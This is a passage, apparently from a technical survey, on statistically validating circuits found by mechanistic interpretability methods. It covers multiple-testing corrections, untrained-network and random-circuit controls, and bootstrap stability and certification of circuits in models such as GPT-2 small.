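The tester can update the suspicion after every result, as long as they set the probabilities for each draw before seeing its score. Drawing partly from the target keeps the weights small. If each draw has a 70% chance of coming from the target, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Asiaee's proof covers adaptively chosen interventions on randomly drawn inputs, but the same weighting works for templates if the tester knows the probability of every draw. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a related test in which auditors don't have to specify the subgroups or the sampling strategy in advance.

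Failure-directed sampling did not speed up the MNIST tests overall. Asiaee compared ordinary random sampling with a sampler that favoured units involved in earlier failures, using five seeds for each. To show that a poor network's fidelity was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 samples and the failure-directed sampler needed 118, although the latter was faster on three of the five seeds. To show that a borderline network's fidelity was at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217 for random sampling and 3,800 for the failure-directed sampler. Five seeds are few, but these results give little reason to use failure-directed sampling for speed. Its benefit is that a tester can study the failures and still report an unbiased average.

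### A revised circuit is a new quantity

All of these guarantees cover one quantity, fixed before the first sample. If a researcher studies the failures and adds a head, the new circuit has a different true score, and the old confidence sequence does not apply to it. Changing the metric, ablation or prompts also requires a new sequence. The researcher can change the pass threshold afterward, because the interval does not depend on it. Someone who hoped to certify 0.95 can report the lower limit reached, say 0.93, without further correction.

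The revised circuit needs fresh prompts because the old ones influenced its design, so a bettor who reused them would know part of the outcome before betting. The pass/fail holdout can be reused because it hides the scores, but with this method the researcher sees every score and so needs new prompts for each revision.

Each revision also needs its own share of the allowed error. Twenty revisions tested on fresh prompts, each with a 5% risk, give up to a 64% chance of at least one false certificate if the tests are independent. To keep the total risk at 5%, a researcher who plans at most 20 revisions can allow each one a 0.25% risk. The bettor must then turn one unit into 400 instead of 20. In the example with constant scores of 0.972, this only doubles the number of prompts per test, from 85 to 170.

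If the number of revisions is unknown, the researcher can reuse the formula for δ_n, with n now counting revisions. The first revision gets a risk of 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. For the tenth, the bettor would have to reach about 3,300, which takes 2.7 times as many prompts as a single test at 5%. Failed and abandoned revisions must stay in the count, or the risks could add up to more than 5%.

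### Testing many candidates at once

Researchers often have a list of candidates before testing begins, such as 20 circuits from different settings or all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. With K candidates, the Bonferroni correction allows each interval at most a δ/K chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most δ, so researchers can pick whichever candidate looks best and still trust its interval. They can test all the candidates on the same set of fresh prompts, because the correction holds however strongly the scores are correlated.

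With a Bonferroni correction for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the bettor's money must reach about 650,000 instead of 20. Because the money grows by multiplication, this takes only about 4.5 times as many prompts at the same growth rate. Still, for a list this long, a researcher may not need every entry to be right.

The false discovery rate is the average share of false candidates among those that pass, with the share counted as zero when none pass. The standard way to control it, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, assumes that the test results are independent or correlated only in certain ways, which is hard to justify for circuits that share edges and prompts. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the procedure to use e-values. An e-value is the bettor's money at the end of a test. Their version, e-BH, controls the false discovery rate under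 any form of dependence between the tests.

Suppose a researcher tests ten heads, betting for each one against the hypothesis that restoring the head recovers at most 5% of the behaviour. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, e-BH ranks the e-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least 10/(0.05k). It then passes the top k heads.

| Rank k | E-value | Bonferroni threshold | e-BH threshold |
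|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 95 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 200 | 67 |
| 4 | 52 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 12 | 200 | 40 |

If the other five e-values are below 12, Bonferroni passes only the first head, but e-BH passes four. The second head misses the threshold in its own row but still passes because the fourth head meets the threshold for k = 4.

With a single hypothesis, it is safe to use the highest e-value reached during testing, because Ville's inequality covers every moment. With several, the researcher has to use each e-value as it stands when testing stops, as Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) show in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*. For two candidates at a 5% level, e-BH passes one if its e-value is at least 40, or both if both are at least 20. Suppose the first stands at 25 and the second at 15, and after more prompts the first stands at 15 and the second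 at 25. Neither passes at either time, but a researcher who used the highest e-value for each would pass both. In a case that Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed, this mistake raised the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times the stated level. They also describe a correction that makes the highest e-values safe to use, though it detects fewer real effects.

Asiaee did not correct for multiple comparisons in the IOI table, so each interval has its own 5% risk of error. For scans of many components, Asiaee recommends Bonferroni and names e-BH as the next step. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for circuit validation, citing concerns about cherry-picked examples.

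False discovery control suits early work, when a researcher wants a list of heads worth studying and can tolerate a few mistakes. It is not enough for a paper that presents one circuit from such a list, because the 5% false discovery rate is an average over the list, and an entry picked out afterwards may be much more likely than that to be false. To support a claim about one circuit, the researcher needs a Bonferroni correction or a new test of that circuit on fresh prompts.

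## Comparison with random circuits and untrained networks

Fresh prompts and valid intervals guard against luck in the prompts. They don't show whether the same search would have scored just as well on a network with no mechanism for the task. In such a network, a search might still assemble edges that produce the right output together, although the intact network never uses them that way. The resulting circuit could then do well on every new prompt. To find out how likely this is, researchers need a control, meaning a case in which there is nothing to find. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are:

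- **Random circuits.** Compare the circuit with randomly chosen ones of the same size from the same network.
- **A repeated search.** Run the whole search again with shuffled labels, or on an untrained network, whose weights are still random numbers.
- **A known mechanism.** Run the search on a network that researchers built to contain a particular circuit, and check whether the search finds it.

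### Why random circuits are a weak control

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a random-circuit control, comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs that have the same number of edges. Every circuit beats all 100. The paper takes this result, together with ablation results, as evidence that the circuits are not artifacts of the extraction procedure.

The random comparison adds little to that case, because only the 75 circuits came out of a search. Suppose a search only draws circuits at random and keeps the most faithful one. That circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of 100 new random circuits, which is enough to show at the 5% level that it beats more than 90% of all such random circuits. If no scores are tied, the chance of passing depends only on how many circuits the search drew.

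| Circuits drawn by the search | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 100 | 97% |

These figures hold for any network, trained or not. Held-out prompts don't solve the problem either, because some random circuits really are better than others. Search methods are much more efficient than drawing 100 circuits at random, so nearly all the circuits they find should pass. A fair control should allow as much selection as the search did. If the researcher kept the best of 100 circuits, each control score should also be the best of 100.

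### The tests of Shi and colleagues

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the idea of a good circuit into formal tests and applies them to six published circuits. The IOI and year-completion ("greater-than") circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the induction and Python documentation circuits come from smaller transformers. The other two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known. One Tracr program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are x.

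Each of the three strict tests has the null hypothesis that the circuit has the desired property. A circuit passes if the test does not reject this hypothesis.

**Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. With a tolerance of 0.1, the null hypothesis is

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2| < 0.1

so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

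If the circuit performs all of the model's computation for the task, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task. The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the model's score with the circuit ablated is statistically independent of the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores, then shuffled the pairings to see how much dependence would appear by chance.

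The minimality test checks whether every edge in a circuit matters. To estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task. For each edge in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a larger effect than removing over 90% of these added edges. Rejecting this hypothesis for even one edge, after a Bonferroni correction, means the circuit is not minimal. The test assumes that the added paths are useless. If the circuit is incomplete, a random path may supply something it lacks, which would make the original edges look less important by comparison.

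| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the published results table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text makes clear that ticks are passes.)

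A failure in this table is stronger evidence than a pass, because a circuit can pass for lack of data. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 30% of prompts. If it is tested on 20 prompts and wins 6, it passes the equivalence test, because a circuit with a true rate of 40% would win 6 or fewer a quarter of the time. The same 30% rate clearly fails when there are 200 prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

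The failures on GPT-2 small are also unsurprising. The IOI circuit's average logit difference is smaller than the model's, so the model probably outperforms the circuit on most prompts. The minimality failures are more useful for improving the circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

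They also ran two more lenient tests, in which a circuit has to beat random circuits made of complete paths from input to output. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds because even large random circuits break easily. If a task depends on 50 particular edges, a random circuit that includes each edge with probability 0.9 will include all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks. This is true, but it would also be true of circuits found by almost any competent search.

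The other lenient test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Ablating each of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits came from the whole model, ablating the Python documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage. On IOI and greater-than, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when Shi and colleagues patched in values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. A collapse after ablation can therefore partly reflect the choice of corrupted prompts. The same caution may apply to the ablation results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits.

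Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. Asiaee's confidence sequences require positive evidence for a circuit, so a circuit tested on too few prompts fails instead of passing. They still test only one finished circuit, although the most relevant control for a long search is another search.

### Repeating the search on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should routinely run their complete method on networks known to contain no relevant mechanism.

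For a circuit, the procedure would be:

1. Run the whole search on the trained network and record the final score.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Run the same search on each of them, including any tuning, and record the final scores.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of control scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The p-value is valid for any number of control networks, B, but it can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 20 control networks, the minimum is 0.048.

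Untrained-network controls are better than random-circuit controls because the tuning is repeated on each one. Gao and colleagues tried 256 candidate circuits per task, so 20 controls would take another 5,120 pruning runs for each task. Running each control once, with settings already tuned on the real network, would take less compute, but it would again compare the best of many candidates with controls that had only one attempt each. Manual revisions are even harder to repeat, since few people would spend weeks improving the circuit of a network they knew to be untrained.

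Normalised faithfulness can be misleading when the network cannot do the task, because it divides by the difference between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, which is then close to zero. A researcher could instead use the circuit's raw logit difference, or the share of prompts on which it prefers the right name.

Shuffling the labels provides a control without new networks. On IOI, one can choose at random which of the two names counts as correct for each prompt, then search for a circuit that gives that name the higher logit. This works only if the search uses the labels. Edge Pruning, and ACDC when it uses KL divergence, select circuits that match the full model's predictions, so shuffling the labels would not change their results.

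*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates its test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes were trained to identify the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the untrained copies. Much of the information the probes found was already in the words themselves and was still available after passing through random layers.

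Features show a similar pattern. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for groups of a model's dimensions that respond to a recognisable kind of token, then repeats the same procedure on untrained models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained and untrained versions scored 0.801 and 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The untrained networks' margin over chance was 36% to 52% of the trained models' margin. Training clearly seems to matter, but one random network per architecture is too few to show how much the control scores vary. By the formula above, a single control can't give a p-value below 0.5.

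Punzo and colleagues removed their animacy circuit's edges from the model, reran EAP-IG on what remained, and tested the same range of circuit sizes. Even the best new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour in any of the four models. They take this as evidence that their circuit is not just one of many equivalent sets of edges. The result is evidence against a separate backup circuit, at least one that EAP-IG could find. But removing the original circuit's edges would also have broken any alternative that shared even one essential edge with it.

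### High scores from networks that cannot do the task

The case for untrained controls is even clearer in causal abstraction, a related area of interpretability. There, the researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out, rather than looking for a subset of edges.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations thought to encode the first pair's result from one run into the other. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer the algorithm would give with the same swap.

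The researcher first has to know where the network stores the result. One way to locate it is with an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables, some of which represent the result. The map is reversible, so the researcher can swap in new values for those variables and convert the full set back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the swaps work as well as possible, so locating the result this way also involves a search.

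Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, this search can always succeed. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
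- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify each input from its activations and can produce activations that give any desired answer. It can therefore link inputs to answers however the algorithm requires, and the researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they fail its last condition, but the experiments do. On the pairs task, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA in a small network with random weights, in the best of five runs. On IOI, Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia models, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A complex enough map gave nearly perfect IIA at every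 checkpoint, including the one from before training began.

The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums and so have much less capacity to perform the task themselves. In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a useful measure should, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may be learning part of the task too.

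Splitting the prompts by name also revealed a problem that did not show up with an ordinary held-out set. The complex maps' IIA on IOI was low when the training and test prompts used different names.

Linear maps can produce spurious features even in trained networks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that stores the gender of a sentence's subject in one direction of its activations and controls whether the next verb is singular or plural in another. Although the two are unrelated, a linear map can combine the directions so that swapping "man" for "woman" appears to change "is" to "are". They report finding such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Comparison with an untrained network might not reveal this problem, because that network may lack a direction that controls the verb. A better control would be to search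 the trained network for a rule it plainly does not follow, such as using plural verbs after "woman".

### Trained masks can build a solution

Circuit searches that train masks raise a similar concern. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough network with random weights contains subnetworks that can do a task well. Training a mask then only has to select which parts to keep, without changing any weights. If this works in an untrained network, finding a mask that does the task well does not show that the intact network was using the circuit.

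Selecting components can create a behaviour that the full network lacks. For example, suppose ten components each raise the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.3, and ten others each lower it by 0.3. The full network has no preference between the names, but a mask that keeps only the first ten gives a logit difference of 3.0. Training the mask to match the full network's predictions, as Edge Pruning does, would rule out this circuit. But when the full network already does the task well, matching its output and doing the task are nearly the same goal, and a route created by the selection could satisfy both.

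Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, argue that the risk of finding the wrong mechanism is greatest with zero or mean ablation. These methods put the network in unusual states, so mask training may find a way to compensate for the ablation instead of the mechanism the network normally uses. They recommend patching in values from corrupted prompts, which push the model towards a different answer.

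Their comparison of methods on IOI supports this concern. DiscoGP, which masks individual weights as well as edges, found a circuit with 93.1% accuracy, a logit difference of 8.75 and a KL divergence from the full model of 6.69. This circuit usually gets the right name, but its predictions are very unlike the model's. A circuit from Edge Pruning had 95.2% accuracy, a logit difference of 3.62 and a divergence of 0.17. Haider and colleagues' own circuit was in between, with a logit difference of 5.01 and a divergence of 0.47. Even with corrupted patching, it favoured the right name more strongly than the Edge Pruning circuit did, perhaps because their training objective directly rewards a large logit difference.

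Corrupted patching also has drawbacks, as ACDC's poor results with it on compiled transformers showed. Training the same masks on an untrained GPT-2 would be a more direct check. If they scored nearly as well there, the score on the trained model would be weak evidence about its mechanism.

### Networks with a known mechanism

A method that finds nothing in an untrained network might be bad at finding circuits, so researchers also need to test it on a network with a known circuit, such as a Tracr model. Researchers can then compare edges directly, as well as scores, by counting the correct edges the search missed and the irrelevant ones it included.

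Shi and colleagues checked their tests on the two Tracr circuits, and both circuits passed every test. This is reassuring, since a useful test should accept a correct circuit, but it doesn't show that the tests would reject an incorrect one. A researcher could check this by removing one necessary edge from a Tracr circuit, or adding ten useless ones, and seeing whether the tests reject the altered circuit.

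Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on GPT-2. InterpBench is a benchmark of small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit, which makes them somewhat closer to ordinary models. Even when the mechanism is known, a wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the right one.

### Choosing the alternative to test against

The architecture and the search might produce a high score even without training. Running the same search on an untrained network tests this explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should state which alternative explanation they are testing and choose a control to match.

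| Control | What a higher score on the real network supports |
|---|---|
| New random weights everywhere | Training contributed to the score |
| New random weights in one block of layers | What that block learned contributed |
| Trained word vectors, random weights in all later layers | The later layers add something that the word vectors lack |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Later training contributed |
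| Shuffled labels | The score depends on the correct answers |

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the paper's third experiment, probes used activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the vectors passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing could have credited the whole result to the model's computation, when most of it came from the word vectors.

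These controls can take little compute, since randomising one block or rotating the activations at one layer needs no retraining. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, so researchers can search freely first and run the controls once they have a claim to defend.

But beating a control is a weak test, according to the paper. A score far better than any untrained network's can still fit several incompatible explanations. The paper gives a minimal example of redundant sub-circuits. Components A and B each copy an input X, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Under zero ablation, each component alone is perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them because they are the same size.

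A different intervention does distinguish the circuits. If the researcher forces A to be 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit containing only B is unaffected by this change and wrongly outputs 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Neither more prompts nor an untrained control would have distinguished them. In a large network, however, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

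## Stability under new samples and other reasonable settings

If a network contains two interchangeable components, like A and B in the last example, slightly different prompts may change which one a search returns. Researchers can find out how much a circuit depends on the choice of prompts and settings by repeating the search with different ones and comparing the results.

### Resampling the prompts

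Bootstrap resampling imitates drawing a new discovery set without new prompts. From a set of N prompts, the researcher draws N at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and, when N is large, about 37% are left out. The researcher runs the whole search on the resampled set, repeats the draw and the search perhaps 100 times, and compares the circuits.

Take a search that scores three edges on four prompts and keeps the two edges with the highest averages.

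| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The full set gives the circuit {A, B}. A resample with prompts 1, 1, 2 and 4 also gives {A, B}, but prompts 2, 3, 3 and 4 give {A, C}, and so do prompts 1, 2, 3 and 3. The Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by edges in at least one circuit) is 1 for the two resamples that give {A, C} and 1/3 for the other two pairs, so the three resamples have a mean similarity of 0.56. Edge A appears every time. The other edge varies between B and C, even though the network is unchanged, because their averages are close and they matter on different prompts.

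The similarity between two circuits cannot exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. A 10-edge circuit contained in a 1,000-edge circuit scores only 0.01, even though the two do not conflict.

### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced instability from single edges to whole circuits. They first measured the exact effect, on each prompt, of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. EAP's estimates were noisier, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. An error of that size would rarely drop a strong edge from the circuit, but it could easily reorder the edges near the cutoff.

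They then ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and year completion. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions.

| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
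| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The bootstrap circuits varied most, which is odd because a new dataset should add at least as much sampling noise as resampling an old one. The rows may not be fully comparable. For example, the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had errors above 0.7 in a separate test of different settings. The high errors also limit what the overlap figures can show, because many of these circuits were poor to begin with. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts would fail most faithfulness thresholds anyway.

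Circuits can perform about equally well and still share few edges. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and ablation. On year completion, six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but the Jaccard similarity between one of these six and each of the other five was only 0.09 to 0.57.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean similarity over at least 100 bootstrap resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

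#### Noise and real differences between prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates three kinds of variance in EAP-IG's results:

- Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts.
- Sample-wise variance concerns a single circuit, whose faithfulness can be good on average but fluctuate widely from prompt to prompt.

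The paper introduces a search method, CEAP, that reduces resampling variance. It attributes rephrasing variance to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different templates, so a better estimate would not remove this variance. It considers sample-wise variance largely harmless because extremely bad scores often come from how the metric is defined. For example, a ratio can become huge on a prompt where the full model barely outperforms the empty circuit.

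This agrees with Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits often fail on other variants of their task. But the paper goes further and argues that no circuit can fully explain a task, because a task can appear in countless templates. Variance under rephrasing does not establish this by itself, since one larger circuit could contain the routes for many templates, just as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit handled both addition and entity binding. Because of this variance, though, researchers should resample within templates and between them separately, since more prompts will fix only the instability within templates.

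### Keeping edges with a consistent sign

One remedy is to drop unstable edges before building the circuit. An edge's attribution score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of prompts. Among edges whose average score was not practically zero, 9.1% changed sign across samples on IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

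Their filter draws τ bootstrap resamples, usually 10, and computes each edge's mean score μ and standard deviation σ across them. It keeps the edge if the whole interval

μ ± 1.96σ/√τ

lies on one side of a chosen threshold.

This interval is too narrow to show that an edge's sign would hold up on new prompts. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the standard error of the edge's score, so it should not be divided by √τ, the square root of the number of resamples. For an edge with mean score μ = 0.02 and standard deviation σ = 0.02 across 10 resamples, the published formula gives an interval of 0.008 to 0.032, and the edge passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval is −0.019 to 0.059, and the edge fails. A researcher using the published formula could get almost any edge past that threshold by adding resamples, without collecting new prompts.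 The 95% label is therefore misleading, though the filter may still be useful for ranking edges by consistency.

Nikankin and colleagues judged the filter by faithfulness, not by whether it increased overlap between circuits. The filter improved the benchmark's first metric, which rewards high performance, for all six combinations of model and task on the validation prompts. It worsened the second metric, which measures how closely circuits match the model, for four of the six. On IOI in Qwen2.5, the distance from the model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A filter that keeps consistently helpful edges can therefore raise performance while making the circuit less like the model.

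For their final entry on the performance metric, they combined the filter with a better method of assembling edges. They chose this combination on the validation prompts, where it beat the baseline in five cases and tied in the sixth, with an average gain of 0.147. On the public test set, it beat the baseline in four cases and lost in two, with an average gain of 0.024. These averages are rough because scores on different tasks are not strictly comparable, but one would expect this drop after choosing among several combinations.

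### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead of an observed overlap. Its procedure works with any search method.

1. Delete each prompt with probability p, independently, and run the search on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
3. Certify an edge as "in" if its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, with allowance for sampling error and for testing many edges.
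4. Certify it as "out" if its exclusion rate is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the discovery set, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one prompt. Suppose someone replaces r prompts. In any run, all r replacements disappear with probability p^r, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before the edit. The edits can therefore change an edge's inclusion rate by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that starts above τ will remain in the majority of runs if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 1/2, which gives

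r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

For IOI on GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report results with τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95. The formula gives 9.96, which they round down to 9 edits in a set of 100 prompts.

The proof shows only that such edits cannot reverse the majority vote on an edge, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit is unchanged. With nine edits, an edge's inclusion rate could fall from 0.90 to 0.53. Most runs would still include the edge, but the rate would be below the 0.90 threshold, so the procedure would abstain and the edge would drop out of the new certified circuit. Someone who repeats the certification on the edited prompts could therefore get a different list of edges.

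The largest radii, 42 to 59 edits, also need careful reading. They come from year completion and a harder version of IOI, where the deletion rate was 0.99. With 100 prompts, a sample drawn at that rate keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of samples are empty. If the program redraws empty samples, the formula for the guarantee no longer holds exactly, because requiring at least one prompt makes an edited prompt more likely to survive.

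On held-out prompts of the original kind, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits (100%) with fewer edges. They used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30% on IOI, and 1% instead of 4% on year completion. On harder IOI prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit.

Selection probably contributed to these differences. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p for each task, then reported the one with the highest accuracy on each kind of test prompt, breaking ties in favour of the smaller circuit. The ordinary method had no such settings to tune. Each test set had only 100 prompts, so an accuracy of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03.

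Certification need not take much longer than an ordinary search. In an image model, saving each image's scores and reusing them cut the time for 1,000 runs from 1,007 seconds to 2.4 seconds. But the guarantee covers only changes in the discovery set. The search method, ablation and metric must stay the same, and another research group might choose all three differently.

### Changing the analyst's settings

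*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), is the precedent for studying these choices. According to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller et al. surveyed ways of measuring faithfulness by ablation and found that seemingly insignificant changes could greatly alter the scores. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

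Some researchers test a circuit by keeping only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second test is easier because it restores edges that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, switching to the easier test raised accuracy by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 for one set of edges in Pythia 1.4B.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts based on circuits. The analysis plan, registered before the main run, varied seven choices at once: seven search objectives, seven ablations, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. All the options came from published software. Some ablations do not use corrupted prompts, so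 there were 18,480 distinct specifications rather than 23,520. One search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840.

A fixed program turned each circuit on GPT-2 small's IOI task into a claim about where the behaviour occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. Two randomly chosen specifications had a 73.2% chance of giving different claims (the flip rate). The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). The median Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

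No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other choice left it at 70% or more. The seed here determines which prompts the program samples, and changing it made almost no difference.

#### Circuit size and discarded specifications

Mahale acknowledges weaknesses in these figures. The other 8,279 specifications, or 52.3%, produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the losses were very uneven across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which usually means the damage done by removing the circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while sufficiency lost 3,083. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, and a different threshold rule might have produced a different flip rate.

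Circuit size is an even bigger problem. The surviving circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and size was part of the claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27. It was also about 0.27 when the claims mentioned only the layers. Random circuits had flip rates of 0.42 and 0.38 in the same two comparisons, so the searches were finding something about the model.

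The average flip rate of 0.27 combines very different rates for different circuit sizes. Circuits with 10 edges and circuits with 10,000 edges account for 89% of the equal-size pairs, and their flip rates were 0.45 and zero, respectively. The agreement among 10,000-edge circuits means little, because random circuits of that size touch every component and so also always gave the same claim. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 0.34 and 0.58, so analysts with small or medium circuits of the same size would often disagree about which layers matter.

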